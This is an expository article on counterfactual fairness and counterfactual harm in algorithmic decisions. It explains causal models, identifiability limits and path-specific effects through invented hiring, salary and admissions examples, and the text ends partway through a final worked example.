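# Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual harm: what to do when data cannot settle the counterfactual

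## The definitions, and the three kinds of causal question

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for decisions about individuals that a statistical model makes or helps to make, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to, or how much to charge for car insurance. A decision meets the criterion if the person would have faced the same decision had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed it when most work on fair algorithms compared rates in recorded data, such as the shares of men and women who got a loan. Counterfactual harm applies a similar comparison to welfare: an action harms someone who would have been better off under some other action. Both ideas depend on claims about something that never happened. Researchers make such claims exact by using a formal language of causes, developed largely by the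 computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### A hiring example

Take an invented firm that gives applicants a test and hires everyone who scores at least 60. Write $A$ for the applicant's group, 0 or 1, with half of the applicants in each, $X$ for the test score and $\hat Y$ for the decision (1 for hired, 0 for rejected). Applicants also differ in schooling, talent, practice and much else that the firm never records. Lump all of this into one background factor $U$, and let it take the values 55, 65 and 75 equally often in both groups. Members of group 1 have less access to coaching for the test, which costs each of them 10 points. So

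$$X = U - 10A, \qquad \hat Y = 1 \text{ if } X \ge 60, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

These equations, plus the proportions for $A$ and $U$, are a structural causal model. Such a model consists of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. The equations run only from cause to effect. If a clerk mistypes a score, the decision may change, but the applicant's schooling does not.

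A causal graph shows which variables feed into which, without the formulas. The hiring graph is $A \to X \to \hat Y$, with another arrow from $U$ into $X$. The score $X$ is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that an arrow only allows for an influence, so the real assumptions of a graph lie in its missing arrows. The hiring graph has no arrow straight from $A$ to $\hat Y$, which assumes that the firm never looks at group membership when it decides. The graph also contains no unmeasured confounding, an unobserved common cause of two variables, which authors usually draw as a dashed two-headed arrow.

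### Seeing, doing, imagining

"What share of each group does the firm hire?" is an observational question, and anyone with the firm's records can answer it by counting. Applicants from group 0 score 55, 65 or 75, so the firm hires two in three. Applicants from group 1 score 45, 55 or 65, so it hires one in three, or $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1) = 1/3$.

An interventional quantity describes what happens when somebody sets a variable. We compute it by replacing that variable's equation with a constant and running the rest of the model as before. Pearl writes setting $A$ to 1 as $do(A = 1)$. In the hiring example, $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid do(A=1))$ is also 1/3, because nothing influences both the group and the score.

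The agreement is a coincidence, and *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example where it fails. A school system fires teachers partly by algorithm, which may be unfair to those whose classes started the year at a low level. In the records, teachers with weak classes and teachers with strong ones are fired at the same rate, 5.8%. But the school's neighbourhood influences both the level of the class and the decision to fire. In the model, the firing rate would be 13% if every teacher had a weak class and 4.4% if every teacher had a strong one. The system's highest firing rate, a quarter, is for teachers with weak classes in rich neighbourhoods, but there are few such teachers, so the raw comparison misses the problem.

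Experimenters cannot randomly assign a person's race, but they can randomise the names on job applications. Kusner and colleagues interpret this as an intervention on one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it.

A counterfactual quantity concerns what would have happened to the same unit under a different setting. An applicant from group 1 scored 55 and the firm rejected her. Would it have hired her had she belonged to group 0? Kusner and colleagues set out the standard three-step procedure for answering this. The first step, abduction, uses what happened to infer the background factors. Since $55 = U - 10$, her $U$ is 65. The second step, action, replaces the equation for $A$ with $A = 0$ and leaves her $U$ unchanged. The third step, prediction, recomputes the model, which gives her a score of 65, so she gets the job.

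Often the evidence does not determine the background factors. Suppose her file shows only her group and the rejection, without the score. Then her $U$ is equally likely to be 55 or 65. At 55 she fails in either group, and at 65 she passes as a member of group 0, so the probability that she would have been hired as a member of group 0 is 1/2. In general, abduction yields a probability distribution over the background factors, so the answer to the counterfactual question is also a probability.

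*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) treats the three kinds of question as levels, each of which needs more detailed information than the one below. Counterfactuals, at the top, span multiple "parallel worlds". *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named the hierarchy after Pearl, with seeing, doing and imagining as its levels. The applicant's case shows what the top level adds, because it uses a fact from the actual world (she scored 55 in group 1) to ask about a world where that fact is false.

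### Why fairness researchers went counterfactual

The criteria in use before 2017 were mostly observational. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups. For example, among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group should get one, and likewise among those who would not.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalised odds, also shows a limitation of all such criteria. It describes two scenarios. In one, the most accurate score relies on a proxy for group membership, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, and this looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's income, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Group, outcome and score have the same joint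 distribution in both scenarios, so any test that uses only those data must pass both scores or fail both. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) generalises the example, proving that no observational criterion can in general determine whether the protected attribute influences a prediction by a route that nobody has accepted as legitimate.

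So the difference that matters lies in the mechanism, and Kusner and colleagues wrote a criterion that refers to it. Write $\hat Y_a$ for the decision that the model yields once the action step has set the person's group to $a$. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ in group $a$,

$$P(\hat Y_a = d \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_{a'} = d \mid x, a)$$

whatever the decision $d$ and whichever other group $a'$ she might have belonged to. The condition after the bar is the same on both sides, so both sides are about the same person, with the same evidence about her background factors. On the left she keeps her group. On the right her group changes, and so does everything downstream of it.

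The invented firm fails because the applicant with $U = 65$ gets the job in one group and not in the other, even though the firm's rule never uses $A$. The rule "hire if $X + 10A \ge 60$" passes, because $X + 10A$ equals $U$. This rule has to use the applicant's group to undo the group's effect. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a linear model, predicting accidents from car colour alone is unfair to that race, while predicting them from colour and race together is fair, because the race term cancels the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to driving.

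A weaker requirement than counterfactual fairness is that $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid do(A = a))$ be equal for all groups. Kusner and colleagues considered this and objected that it constrains only an average. A decision rule could meet it while discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half, because the two effects would balance out.

A safe way to satisfy the full criterion is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, but in practice there are few of these. When Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students, they judged that race and sex had influenced every recorded score, so they had to estimate background factors and predict from those. One version assumed a hidden "knowledge" variable behind all the grades, and another used the part of each score that race and sex left unexplained. Their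 prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, against 0.873 for a model that used every variable. The loss of accuracy is modest, but whether the predictions are fair depends on whether the assumed causal model is right, which the experiment took as given.

### Effects along chosen paths

Sometimes part of the attribute's influence seems acceptable. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants and 34% of its female applicants. Within departments the rates were about equal, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. People who think applicants chose their departments freely will object only to influence that doesn't pass through that choice, while others, who think social pressure shaped it, will object to the whole gap.

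A path-specific effect is the part of an effect that travels along chosen causal paths only. If a recruiter in the hiring example marks down members of group 1 directly, the graph gains an arrow $A \to \hat Y$. To isolate the recruiter's contribution for an applicant from group 1, we change her group as the recruiter perceives it and hold her test score at its value for her actual group. She is then a member of group 0 along the direct path and of group 1 along the path through her test score. Makhlouf and colleagues call such expressions nested counterfactuals, since one hypothetical (the score she would have in a given group) sits inside another. Kusner and colleagues offer a path-dependent version of their criterion, which leaves unchanged the variables that lie on no unfair path.

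### Harm against a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a definition common in philosophy: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Rival accounts exist, largely because this one gives strange answers in some cases. Richens and colleagues replace "had nobody performed it" with a stated default action $\bar a$. The natural default may be a placebo for a medicine, or the standard course of treatment for a doctor accused of negligence. The choice of default matters because an action can be harmless compared with one default and harmful compared with another.

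Let $w$ be the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The harm of action $a$, for a person with characteristics $x$ and outcome $y$, is then

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; w(\bar a,x,y^*) - w(a,x,y)\}.$$

We compute the probability with the three steps above: inferring the person's background factors from what happened, switching to the default action, and recomputing the outcome. Taking the maximum counts only the possibilities in which the person would have done better under the default, so those in which they would have done worse cannot offset them.

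Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so an agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer one to the other. But treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, so its expected harm relative to no treatment is 0. The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, assuming that the patients it kills were as likely as the others to die of the disease if untreated.

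When the outcome is either good (1) or bad (0) and the default is the alternative treatment, expected harm equals the share of a population whose outcome is worse under an action than under the alternative. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this share the fraction negatively affected. It is $P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0)$, where $Y(0)$ is a person's outcome under the alternative and $Y(1)$ is their outcome under the action.

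### What data can settle

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it to one value. Formally, let $Q$ be the quantity, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions. $Q$ is identifiable if

$$P_{M_1}(\text{data}) = P_{M_2}(\text{data}) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(M_1) = Q(M_2).$$

If two models produce the same data but different answers for $Q$, then $Q$ is not identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help. Identifiability depends on both the assumptions and the kind of data, so a quantity that cannot be identified from records alone may become identifiable once someone runs an experiment or makes stronger assumptions.

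Because chance decides who gets which treatment, a randomised trial identifies the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, and so the average effect. It does not generally identify how the two outcomes pair up within a person, since each participant shows only one of them. Kallus gives the example of a website that tests a new design against the old and finds that half of users click under each. The same people might click under both designs, in which case the change affects nobody. Or the new design might lose every user who would have clicked under the old one and win over everyone else. The fraction negatively affected is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, but a trial of any size would look the same in both. Kallus proves that this fraction is identifiable only in degenerate cases, where everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under at least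 one of the two designs.

Counterfactual fairness also compares one person under two settings. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot fully settle such comparisons, because infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same distribution, "be it observational or interventional". They advise treating whatever remains of a model as conjecture once it has passed every available test.

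## Why data cannot show that a predictor is counterfactually fair

Kusner and colleagues conceded that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. An auditor could ignore this if those equations gave different counterfactuals for only a few applicants in a thousand, but they can differ for most of the population, even when the data come from a perfect experiment.

### A number that no experiment measures

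Suppose an employer predicts success for everyone who holds a certain qualification and failure for everyone else. The prediction is $\hat Y = W$, where $W = 1$ for people who hold the qualification and $W = 0$ for those who don't. Suppose also that researchers could randomise group membership $A$ at birth, and found that 60% of people get the qualification if $A$ is set to 0 and 70% if it is set to 1.

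Each person has two potential values of $W$, namely $W_0$ in group 0 and $W_1$ in group 1, and only ever shows one of them. Let $h$ be the share of the population who would hold the qualification in group 0 but not in group 1. The two percentages then fix the other shares by subtraction:

| Who holds the qualification | $W_0$ | $W_1$ | Share | If $h = 0$ | If $h = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
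| Would hold it in either group | 1 | 1 | $0.6 - h$ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Would hold it only in group 0 | 1 | 0 | $h$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Would hold it only in group 1 | 0 | 1 | $0.1 + h$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Would hold it in neither | 0 | 0 | $0.3 - h$ | 0.3 | 0 |

No share can be negative, so $h$ lies between 0 and 0.3, and the experiment tells us nothing more about it. The prediction depends on the group for the people in the two middle rows, who make up $0.1 + 2h$ of the population. That could be 10% of people or 70%. For a member of group 0 who holds the qualification, the probability that she would have lacked it in group 1 is $h/0.6$, anywhere from 0 to 0.5. As with the website test, a larger experiment wouldn't narrow these ranges. (If $A$ were a medical treatment and $W$ recovery, $h$ would be the fraction negatively affected.)

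The auditor can still conclude that this predictor is not counterfactually fair, because at least a tenth of the predictions depend on the group whatever $h$ is. A counterfactually fair predictor must have the same average under both settings of $A$, but having the same average doesn't make a predictor counterfactually fair. If the 0.7 were 0.6, the group would have no average effect on the prediction, yet $h$ could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The share of people whose prediction would change is $2h$, so it could be as high as 80%. The predictor would be counterfactually fair only if $h$ were exactly 0.

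Both extremes have simple models. Let $U$ be a background trait, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let members of group 0 get the qualification if $U < 0.6$. If members of group 1 get it under the same condition, $h$ is 0. If they get it when $U > 0.4$, the rate is still 60%, but everyone with $U$ below 0.4 would lose the qualification by moving from group 0 to group 1, and everyone with $U$ above 0.6 would gain it. The second model could hold if $U$ were assertiveness and the qualification depended on interviewers who mark assertive women (group 0) down and assertive men (group 1) up.

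### Two salary models

Plečko and Bareinboim have an example with the same reversal, in which a startup sets salaries. Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, $W$ an employee's performance and $Y$ the salary, measured from some baseline:

$$W = -A + U_W, \qquad Y = A + W + U_Y.$$

The background factors $U_W$ and $U_Y$ are independent and follow a normal distribution centred on 0. Women perform one unit better on average, and an executive's bias gives men one unit more for the same performance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = U_W + U_Y$ for everybody, so no employee's salary would change with their gender, and the salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness. (Plečko and Bareinboim hold this against the criterion, since the bias is still there.)

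Now replace the performance equation with

$$W = -A + (-1)^A\, U_W.$$

The altered equation changes nothing for women. For men it reverses the sign of the background factor $U_W$, but a normal distribution centred on 0 is symmetric, so men's performance has the same distribution as before. A man with $W = 0$ and $U_Y = 0$ earns 1. Under the original equation his $U_W$ is 1, so as a woman he would have performed at 1 and earned 1. Under the altered equation his $U_W$ is −1, so as a woman he would have performed at −1 and earned −1.

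Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the two models have the same causal graph and generate the same records. The models also agree on every experiment. If an experimenter sets $A$, performance has the same distribution in both models, and the salary equation is the same. Setting $W$ overrides the only equation that differs. Setting $Y$ affects nothing else, and setting several variables at once only combines these cases. More generally, when a model has no unmeasured confounding, the recorded distribution determines the result of every intervention on its variables, so models with the same graph that agree on the records must also agree on the experiments.

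Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that the salary example contains no predictor. Silva, a co-author of the original paper, says the criterion was meant to constrain predictions, whereas the salary is an outcome that somebody has already set. This reasonably answers the complaint about the executive's bias, but it doesn't make counterfactual fairness identifiable, because we can add a predictor to the example. Let the prediction be $A + W$. Under the original equation this equals $U_W$ and is counterfactually fair. Under the altered one it equals $(-1)^A U_W$, which changes sign with the employee's gender.

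Silva makes the same point more generally. Suppose a feature $X$ would take the value $X_0$ in group 0 and $X_1$ in group 1, and the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Experiments on $A$ can measure both means and both variances, but not $\rho$, because we never observe both values for the same person. The two salary models are the cases $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = -1$, and every correlation in between fits the data equally well. If someone's $X$ is $z$ standard deviations above her own group's average, we would expect it to be $\rho z$ standard deviations above average in the other group, with a variance of $1 - \rho^2$ in standardized units.

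Silva was answering Rosenblatt and Witter's 2023 claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. His counterexample is a score that standardises $X$ within each group. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair only if $\rho = 1$.

### What the graph and the data do settle

Plečko and Bareinboim work out which comparisons between groups survive this problem. They assume a graph of a common type, which they call the standard fairness model. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) illustrates it with scores for the risk of reoffending: race is the protected attribute, birthplace a covariate that race does not affect, the prior criminal record a mediator and the score the outcome. The attribute and the covariates may share a hidden cause, but the graph allows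 no other unmeasured confounding. Their Theorem 8 then sorts the causal effects of the attribute by the people over whom one averages:

| Effect of race on the score, averaged over | Identifiable from the graph and the records? |
|---|---|
| The whole population | Yes |
| People of one race | Yes |
| People with the same birthplace | Yes |
| People with the same prior record or the same score | No, except in degenerate cases |
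| A single person | No, except in degenerate cases |

A case is degenerate when the effect is zero because the graph has no path that could carry it. The theorem also covers direct and indirect effects separately, which requires an assumption about mediators that no experiment can test.

Whether data can identify an attribute's effect within a group depends on whether the attribute affects the variable that defines the group. A defendant's birthplace would have been the same had his race been different, so we can compare people with the same birthplace across races. His criminal record might have been different, for instance if a judge punishes identical conduct more harshly in one race. To say how the score would change for people with his record, we need the joint distribution of the records a person would have under each race, and we never observe both records for the same person. In the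 qualification example, data can identify the average effect of 0.1 but not $h$.

Counterfactual fairness conditions on all of a person's recorded features, including mediators. Proposition 4 in the same work shows that if at least one mediator lies between the attribute and the outcome, observational data cannot identify the effect for a single person or for people in a given group with given mediator values. This holds even if the graph is fully known and there is no unmeasured confounding. The salary models show that experiments would not help either.

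*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) cites a "counterfactual calculus" that extends Pearl's rules for interventions to statements about several worlds at once. These rules help decide whether the graph and the data determine a quantity, but they can't supply its value when the graph and data allow more than one.

Machine learning doesn't get around this either. *CAFE* (2026) describes a model that predicts individual counterfactual outcomes as probability distributions. These distributions are narrow and centred close to the truth when the data determine the answer, and wide when causal models that produce identical data imply different answers. The evidence is qualitative and comes from a few displayed cases, but this is how a predictor should behave, because a narrow distribution in the second situation would depend on an assumption that the data don't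 supply.

The remaining option, as Makhlouf and colleagues explain, is to start from a complete causal model, including its equations, and use it to infer the background factors. Kusner and colleagues' learning algorithm takes such a model as an input. Plečko and Bareinboim consider this assumption "orders of magnitude stronger" than assuming only a causal graph, since it can require knowing how particular decision-makers think.

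### Three readings of the definition

Researchers disagree partly about what the definition of counterfactual fairness says, and Plečko and Bareinboim find three readings of it. The unit-level reading requires each person's prediction to be the same in both groups, $\hat Y_a(u) = \hat Y_{a'}(u)$ for every value $u$ of the background factors. A mixed reading, which they take to be the literal text of the 2017 paper, writes the condition with probabilities, $P(\hat Y_a(u) = d \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_{a'}(u) = d \mid x, a)$. They prove that this is equivalent to the unit-level reading, because nothing is random once $u$ is fixed. The population-level reading drops $u$ and compares $P(\hat Y_a = d \mid x, a)$ with $P(\hat Y_{a'} = d \mid x, a)$. It requires only that individual differences average to zero among people with the same recorded group and features, so one person's gain could offset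 another's loss.

Silva replies that the population-level formula was always intended, and that the original paper used a capital $U$ to show that the background factors are random. He thinks the readings differ only in "essentially useless scenarios". In his example, the predictor uses a separate random draw for each group, both from the same distribution. Each person would then have the same odds in either group but might get a different result.

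The disagreement between the two readings matters less than the length of the debate suggests. They coincide when a fixed rule computes the prediction from the recorded group and features. A person's actual prediction is then certain given her record, so the population-level formula requires her prediction in the other group to take the same value with certainty, as the unit-level reading does. Proposition 4 applies to both readings, so neither makes the criterion testable.

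### Where a verdict can go wrong

An auditor who declares a predictor counterfactually fair may have the wrong causal graph, may have missed a confounder, or may have chosen the wrong equations for the right graph. These errors need different remedies.

Data alone rarely identify a single causal graph, because a correlation between two variables fits an arrow in either direction. According to *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, background knowledge can settle the direction of more arrows and still leave several graphs possible. The analyst may then be unable to tell whether a variable is downstream of the protected attribute. Knowledge of the subject helps, such as knowing which variable came first.

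Unmeasured confounding is a problem even when every arrow in the causal graph is correct. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) considers hidden factors that link the protected attribute to the covariates, the mediator and the outcome. When all of these are present, the data no longer determine even the average outcome that one group would have had in the other group's place, which Theorem 8 lists as identifiable.

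If the 60% and 70% in the qualification example come from records, and an unknown common cause affects both group and qualification, we cannot learn from the records whether members of group 0 would have held the qualification in group 1. For a member of group 0 who holds it, the probability that they would not have held it in group 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, whereas with randomisation it was at most 0.5. An experiment, or a measurement of the hidden factor, would restore that limit.

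Below the cap, we can learn nothing more from experiments. The remaining uncertainty is about which equations to choose, and it persists even when the graph is correct and there is no confounding. Additive-noise models, for example, remove this uncertainty by assuming that a person's background factor adds the same amount in either group, which sets $\rho$ to 1.

### Predicting only from what the attribute does not affect

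Kusner and colleagues offer one way around this problem. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute, which are variables that no chain of arrows leads to from the attribute. When we change the attribute in the model and keep the person's background factors fixed, the equations that produce non-descendants are unaffected. These variables therefore keep their values, and so does any function of them.

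The argument doesn't depend on the form of the equations or the distribution of the background factors, so the predictor is fair under every set of equations for that graph, even with unmeasured confounding. The only remaining doubt is whether the graph is correct.

Using only non-descendants of the protected attribute discards information. In the qualification example there are no non-descendants, so the employer must treat all applicants alike or draw lots. In the law school predictions, the strict method, which Kusner and colleagues call Level 1, also had no inputs. Silva accepts that a predictor that flips a coin satisfies the criterion, though it is much less accurate.

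The modest loss of accuracy in the law school experiment therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy the safe method loses, because the predictors there used inferred background factors. A background factor is always a non-descendant, so the proof covers it, but only if the inference is right, and the inference depends on the equations. The man in the salary example has a $U_W$ of 1 under one model and −1 under the other, and a predictor built on the first value is unfair if the second is correct. Accuracy doesn't show which model is right either. Dropping race and sex from the inputs gave an error of 0.894, lower than either predictor that used inferred factors, but it kept scores that race and sex had affected.

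Newer methods recover some information by making better use of descendants. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two of them. One learns representations of the actual person and of her counterfactual in the other group, then combines them in a way that ignores their order, for example by averaging. The other averages the predictions for the actual and the counterfactual person, weighted by the probability of each group. Both need the counterfactual person as an input, so they are only as trustworthy as the equations that produced her. In the salary example, averaging the man's actual and counterfactual performance gives 0.5 under one model and −0.5 under the other.

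The strict method's reliability depends on the causal graph, above all on the arrows it leaves out. If an analyst lists a variable as a non-descendant of the attribute when the attribute does affect it, the method no longer guarantees counterfactual fairness, and inspecting the predictor will not reveal the error.

Counterfactual fairness can also permit practices that many people would object to, even when the graph is correct. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of redlining, where lenders reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods and so disproportionately reject some minorities. They don't say whether race affects location or the reverse, and let the two share an unexplained historical cause. In that graph, location is not a descendant of race, so a lender could use it freely and remain counterfactually fair.

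Kusner and colleagues noticed a version of this problem, in which the race of an applicant's mother affects the applicant's own race. They answered that the protected set is then too small and should include the mother's race. Critics took this to mean that every cause of a protected attribute must be protected too. Silva denies that this was ever a requirement and says people should make a value judgement about what to protect before the analysis starts. On his view, the lender has chosen its protected attributes badly. But the lender can't learn this from the criterion, and it can't add hidden causes, such as a history of segregation, because no dataset records them.

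### Who gets into the data

Most of the models above share an assumption that the law school data probably violate. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, note that nearly all causal models in the fairness literature have independent background factors and nothing that causes the protected attribute. Together these conditions imply ignorability, which means that the features people would have in a given group follow the same distribution whichever group they actually belong to. A randomised trial guarantees this. For law school applicants, ignorability means that if all the men who applied had been born female, they would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam, and their marks would have the same distribution as those of the women who did apply. That would have been plainly false in the 1950s.

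Ignorability can fail in a dataset even if it holds in the whole population, because a dataset contains only the people who got into it. Fawkes and colleagues accept the assumption for sex across a whole country, because birth sex is more or less random. They don't accept it for race, because a child's race is correlated with family education, income and neighbourhood from the start. But if society discourages women from studying law, the women who apply anyway may be unusually determined. Sex and determination are then correlated among applicants, although neither causes the other and nothing causes both. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals only if ignorability holds among the selected people.

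This has a consequence that Fawkes and colleagues test on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark from the 1994 US census. Women enter that dataset at about 0.48 times the rate of men. Ignorability among the selected requires that a woman's chance of entering, divided by the average for women, equal the chance she would have had as a man, divided by the average for men. The dataset includes everyone in the census who meets certain conditions, such as positive working hours and earnings above $100, so a woman who meets them enters with probability 1. As a man she would have had to enter with probability 1/0.48, which is more than 2. No model of the usual kind can therefore be right about this dataset, at least if ignorability holds in the wider population. Passing the test, however, would not show that ignorability holds among the selected. For the law school data, Fawkes and colleagues argue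 instead that applying depends on sex and on grades, so ignorability could hold only if the influences happened to cancel exactly.

They add an example where the usual models seem to treat someone badly. A disability halves the time that people can study, and an applicant with the disability reaches law school anyway. She is probably exceptional, but the model compares her with the other disabled applicants, who are exceptional too, and so predicts that she would be an average applicant without the disability. Silva calls the paper excellent but disputes this case. If the disability never raises anyone's score, and the predictor gives positive weight to both the score with the disability and the score without it, then the disabled applicant ranks at least as high as any non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. This is correct, but it doesn't determine how much higher she should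 rank, and selection distorts that amount.

Fawkes and colleagues argue that when no model of the usual kind fits, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model is guaranteed only demographic parity within the dataset. A predictor that uses only recorded non-descendants of the attribute remains counterfactually fair, because selection does not change what the attribute affects, but it may violate demographic parity. For example, if women needed richer parents than men did to apply, a score computed from parental income would favour the women who applied.

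## Path-specific fairness and the assumption no experiment can test

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of a protected attribute on a decision, though many people would object to only some of these influences. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, describe an agency that hires construction workers. An applicant's gender should not directly affect the agency's decision, and neither should the number of children she has. But gender also affects scores on a strength test, and a construction firm can reasonably require strength. An accounting firm would have much less justification for using the same test. The two employers could have identical causal graphs and still need different lists of unfair paths, so the list depends on a judgement about the job.

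The law makes a similar distinction. Nabi and Shpitser quote a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court said the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Plečko and Bareinboim connect the doctrine of disparate treatment, which bars employers from using the protected attribute in the decision, with the direct path from attribute to outcome. If every path counts as unfair, the path-specific criterion becomes counterfactual fairness, according to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022).

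### Which effect to remove

Nabi and Shpitser measure unfairness as the average effect along the unfair paths over the whole population. They set a tolerable range for this effect, find the probability distribution closest to the real one whose unfair effect falls within that range, and predict from this "fair world". They tested the method on risk-assessment records from Broward County, Florida, assuming for illustration that race may influence predicted reoffending through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black while holding convictions fixed multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. That model was 67.8% accurate. Dropping race from the inputs reduced accuracy to 64.0%, while keeping the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced it only to 66.4%.

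Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, objects that this method discards information about individuals, because it averages over every variable that the attribute affects by an unfair path. Under her criterion, a decision about a person is fair if it matches the one that person would have received had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. At Berkeley, the admissions office would have to treat a female applicant as if she were male while keeping her choice of department the same. Chiappa computes this with the usual three steps for counterfactuals but changes the attribute only on the unfair arrows.

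Keeping the individual information requires a stronger assumption, because the inferred background factors depend on the assumed equations, as they did in the two salary models. Chiappa expects these equations to be wrong sometimes, so she trains her model to infer factors that have nearly the same distribution in both groups. This catches some errors, but it wouldn't tell the salary models apart, because the inferred factor follows the same normal distribution for men and women under either set of equations.

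Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, measure the direct effect within a chosen group and, separately, the part of a gap that the protected attribute doesn't cause, which they call spurious. In their example, a company hires only well-educated applicants in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers get fewer jobs, but changing an applicant's religion wouldn't change the hiring decision, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the whole gap is spurious. As with redlining, the causal effects don't settle whether the gap is objectionable.

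### An outcome taken from two worlds

All of these proposals use nested counterfactuals, like the one that isolated the recruiter's bias in the hiring example. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $M$ a mediator and $Y$ the decision. $M(0)$ is the mediator that a person would have in group 0, and $Y(1, M(0))$ is the decision she would get as a member of group 1 if her mediator kept its group-0 value. The direct and indirect effects are then

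$$\text{direct} = E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0,M(0))], \qquad \text{indirect} = E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(1,M(0))].$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because $Y(1,M(0))$ cancels. If researchers could randomise the attribute, they would observe $Y(0,M(0))$ in one arm and $Y(1,M(1))$ in the other, but they would not observe $Y(1,M(0))$ in either.

To get its distribution from data, Chiappa goes through three steps:

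$$\begin{aligned} P(Y(1,M(0)) = y) &= \sum_m P(Y(1,m) = y \mid M(0) = m)\,P(M(0) = m) \\ &= \sum_m P(Y(1,m) = y)\,P(M(0) = m) \\ &= \sum_m P(Y = y \mid A = 1, M = m)\,P(M = m \mid A = 0). \end{aligned}$$

The first line only sorts people by the mediator they would have in group 0. The second drops the condition $M(0)=m$, which is valid if $Y(1,m)$ and $M(0)$ are independent. The third replaces hypothetical quantities with recorded ones, which is valid if there is no unmeasured confounding. If the analyst has recorded the common causes, the same steps work within each group of people who share the same values of those causes. The result is called the mediation formula, and the independence assumptions behind it are together called sequential ignorability.

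Nabi and Shpitser state that $Y(a,m)$ and $M(a')$ are independent for every pair of settings $a$ and $a'$. When the two settings are the same, experiments can provide evidence about this independence. Researchers can set $A$ to 1, let $M$ take its own value, and compare people who ended up with $M=m$ with people on whom they imposed $M=m$. When the settings differ, the independence is a cross-world assumption, meaning one about how the same unit's outcomes under two incompatible settings are related. Researchers cannot make a similar comparison in this case because nobody is in group 0 and group 1 at once.

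### Three companies with the same records

An invented example shows how much can depend on this assumption. A company has two departments, 0 and 1, and each applicant is suited to exactly one of them, $V$. Nobody records $V$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. $M$ is the department she applies to. The company rejects everyone from group 0 and hires an applicant from group 1 exactly when she applies to the department that suits her. So $Y(0,m)=0$, and $Y(1,m)=1$ exactly when $m=V$. Members of group 1 choose a department at random, so $M(1)=W$, where $W$ is a fair coin flip independent of $V$. Group membership is independent of both $V$ and $W$.

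Members of group 0 might apply to the department that suits them ($M(0)=V$), choose by tossing a third independent coin, or apply to the wrong one ($M(0)=1-V$). These are three different causal models, and every possible experiment on $A$ and $M$ gives the same results in all of them:

| The experimenter sets | Department | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| $A=0$ | 0 or 1, equally often | Nobody |
| $A=1$ | 0 or 1, equally often | Half, in each department |
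| $A=0$ and $M$ | As set | Nobody |
| $A=1$ and $M$ | As set | Half |

Setting only $M$ gives a mixture of the last two rows. Since nothing influences $A$, the company's ordinary records match the first two rows. The total effect of group membership is therefore 0.5 in each model. The direct effect is the share of people for whom $M(0)=V$, because the company would hire these people if it treated them as members of group 1 but they applied where they would have applied as members of group 0.

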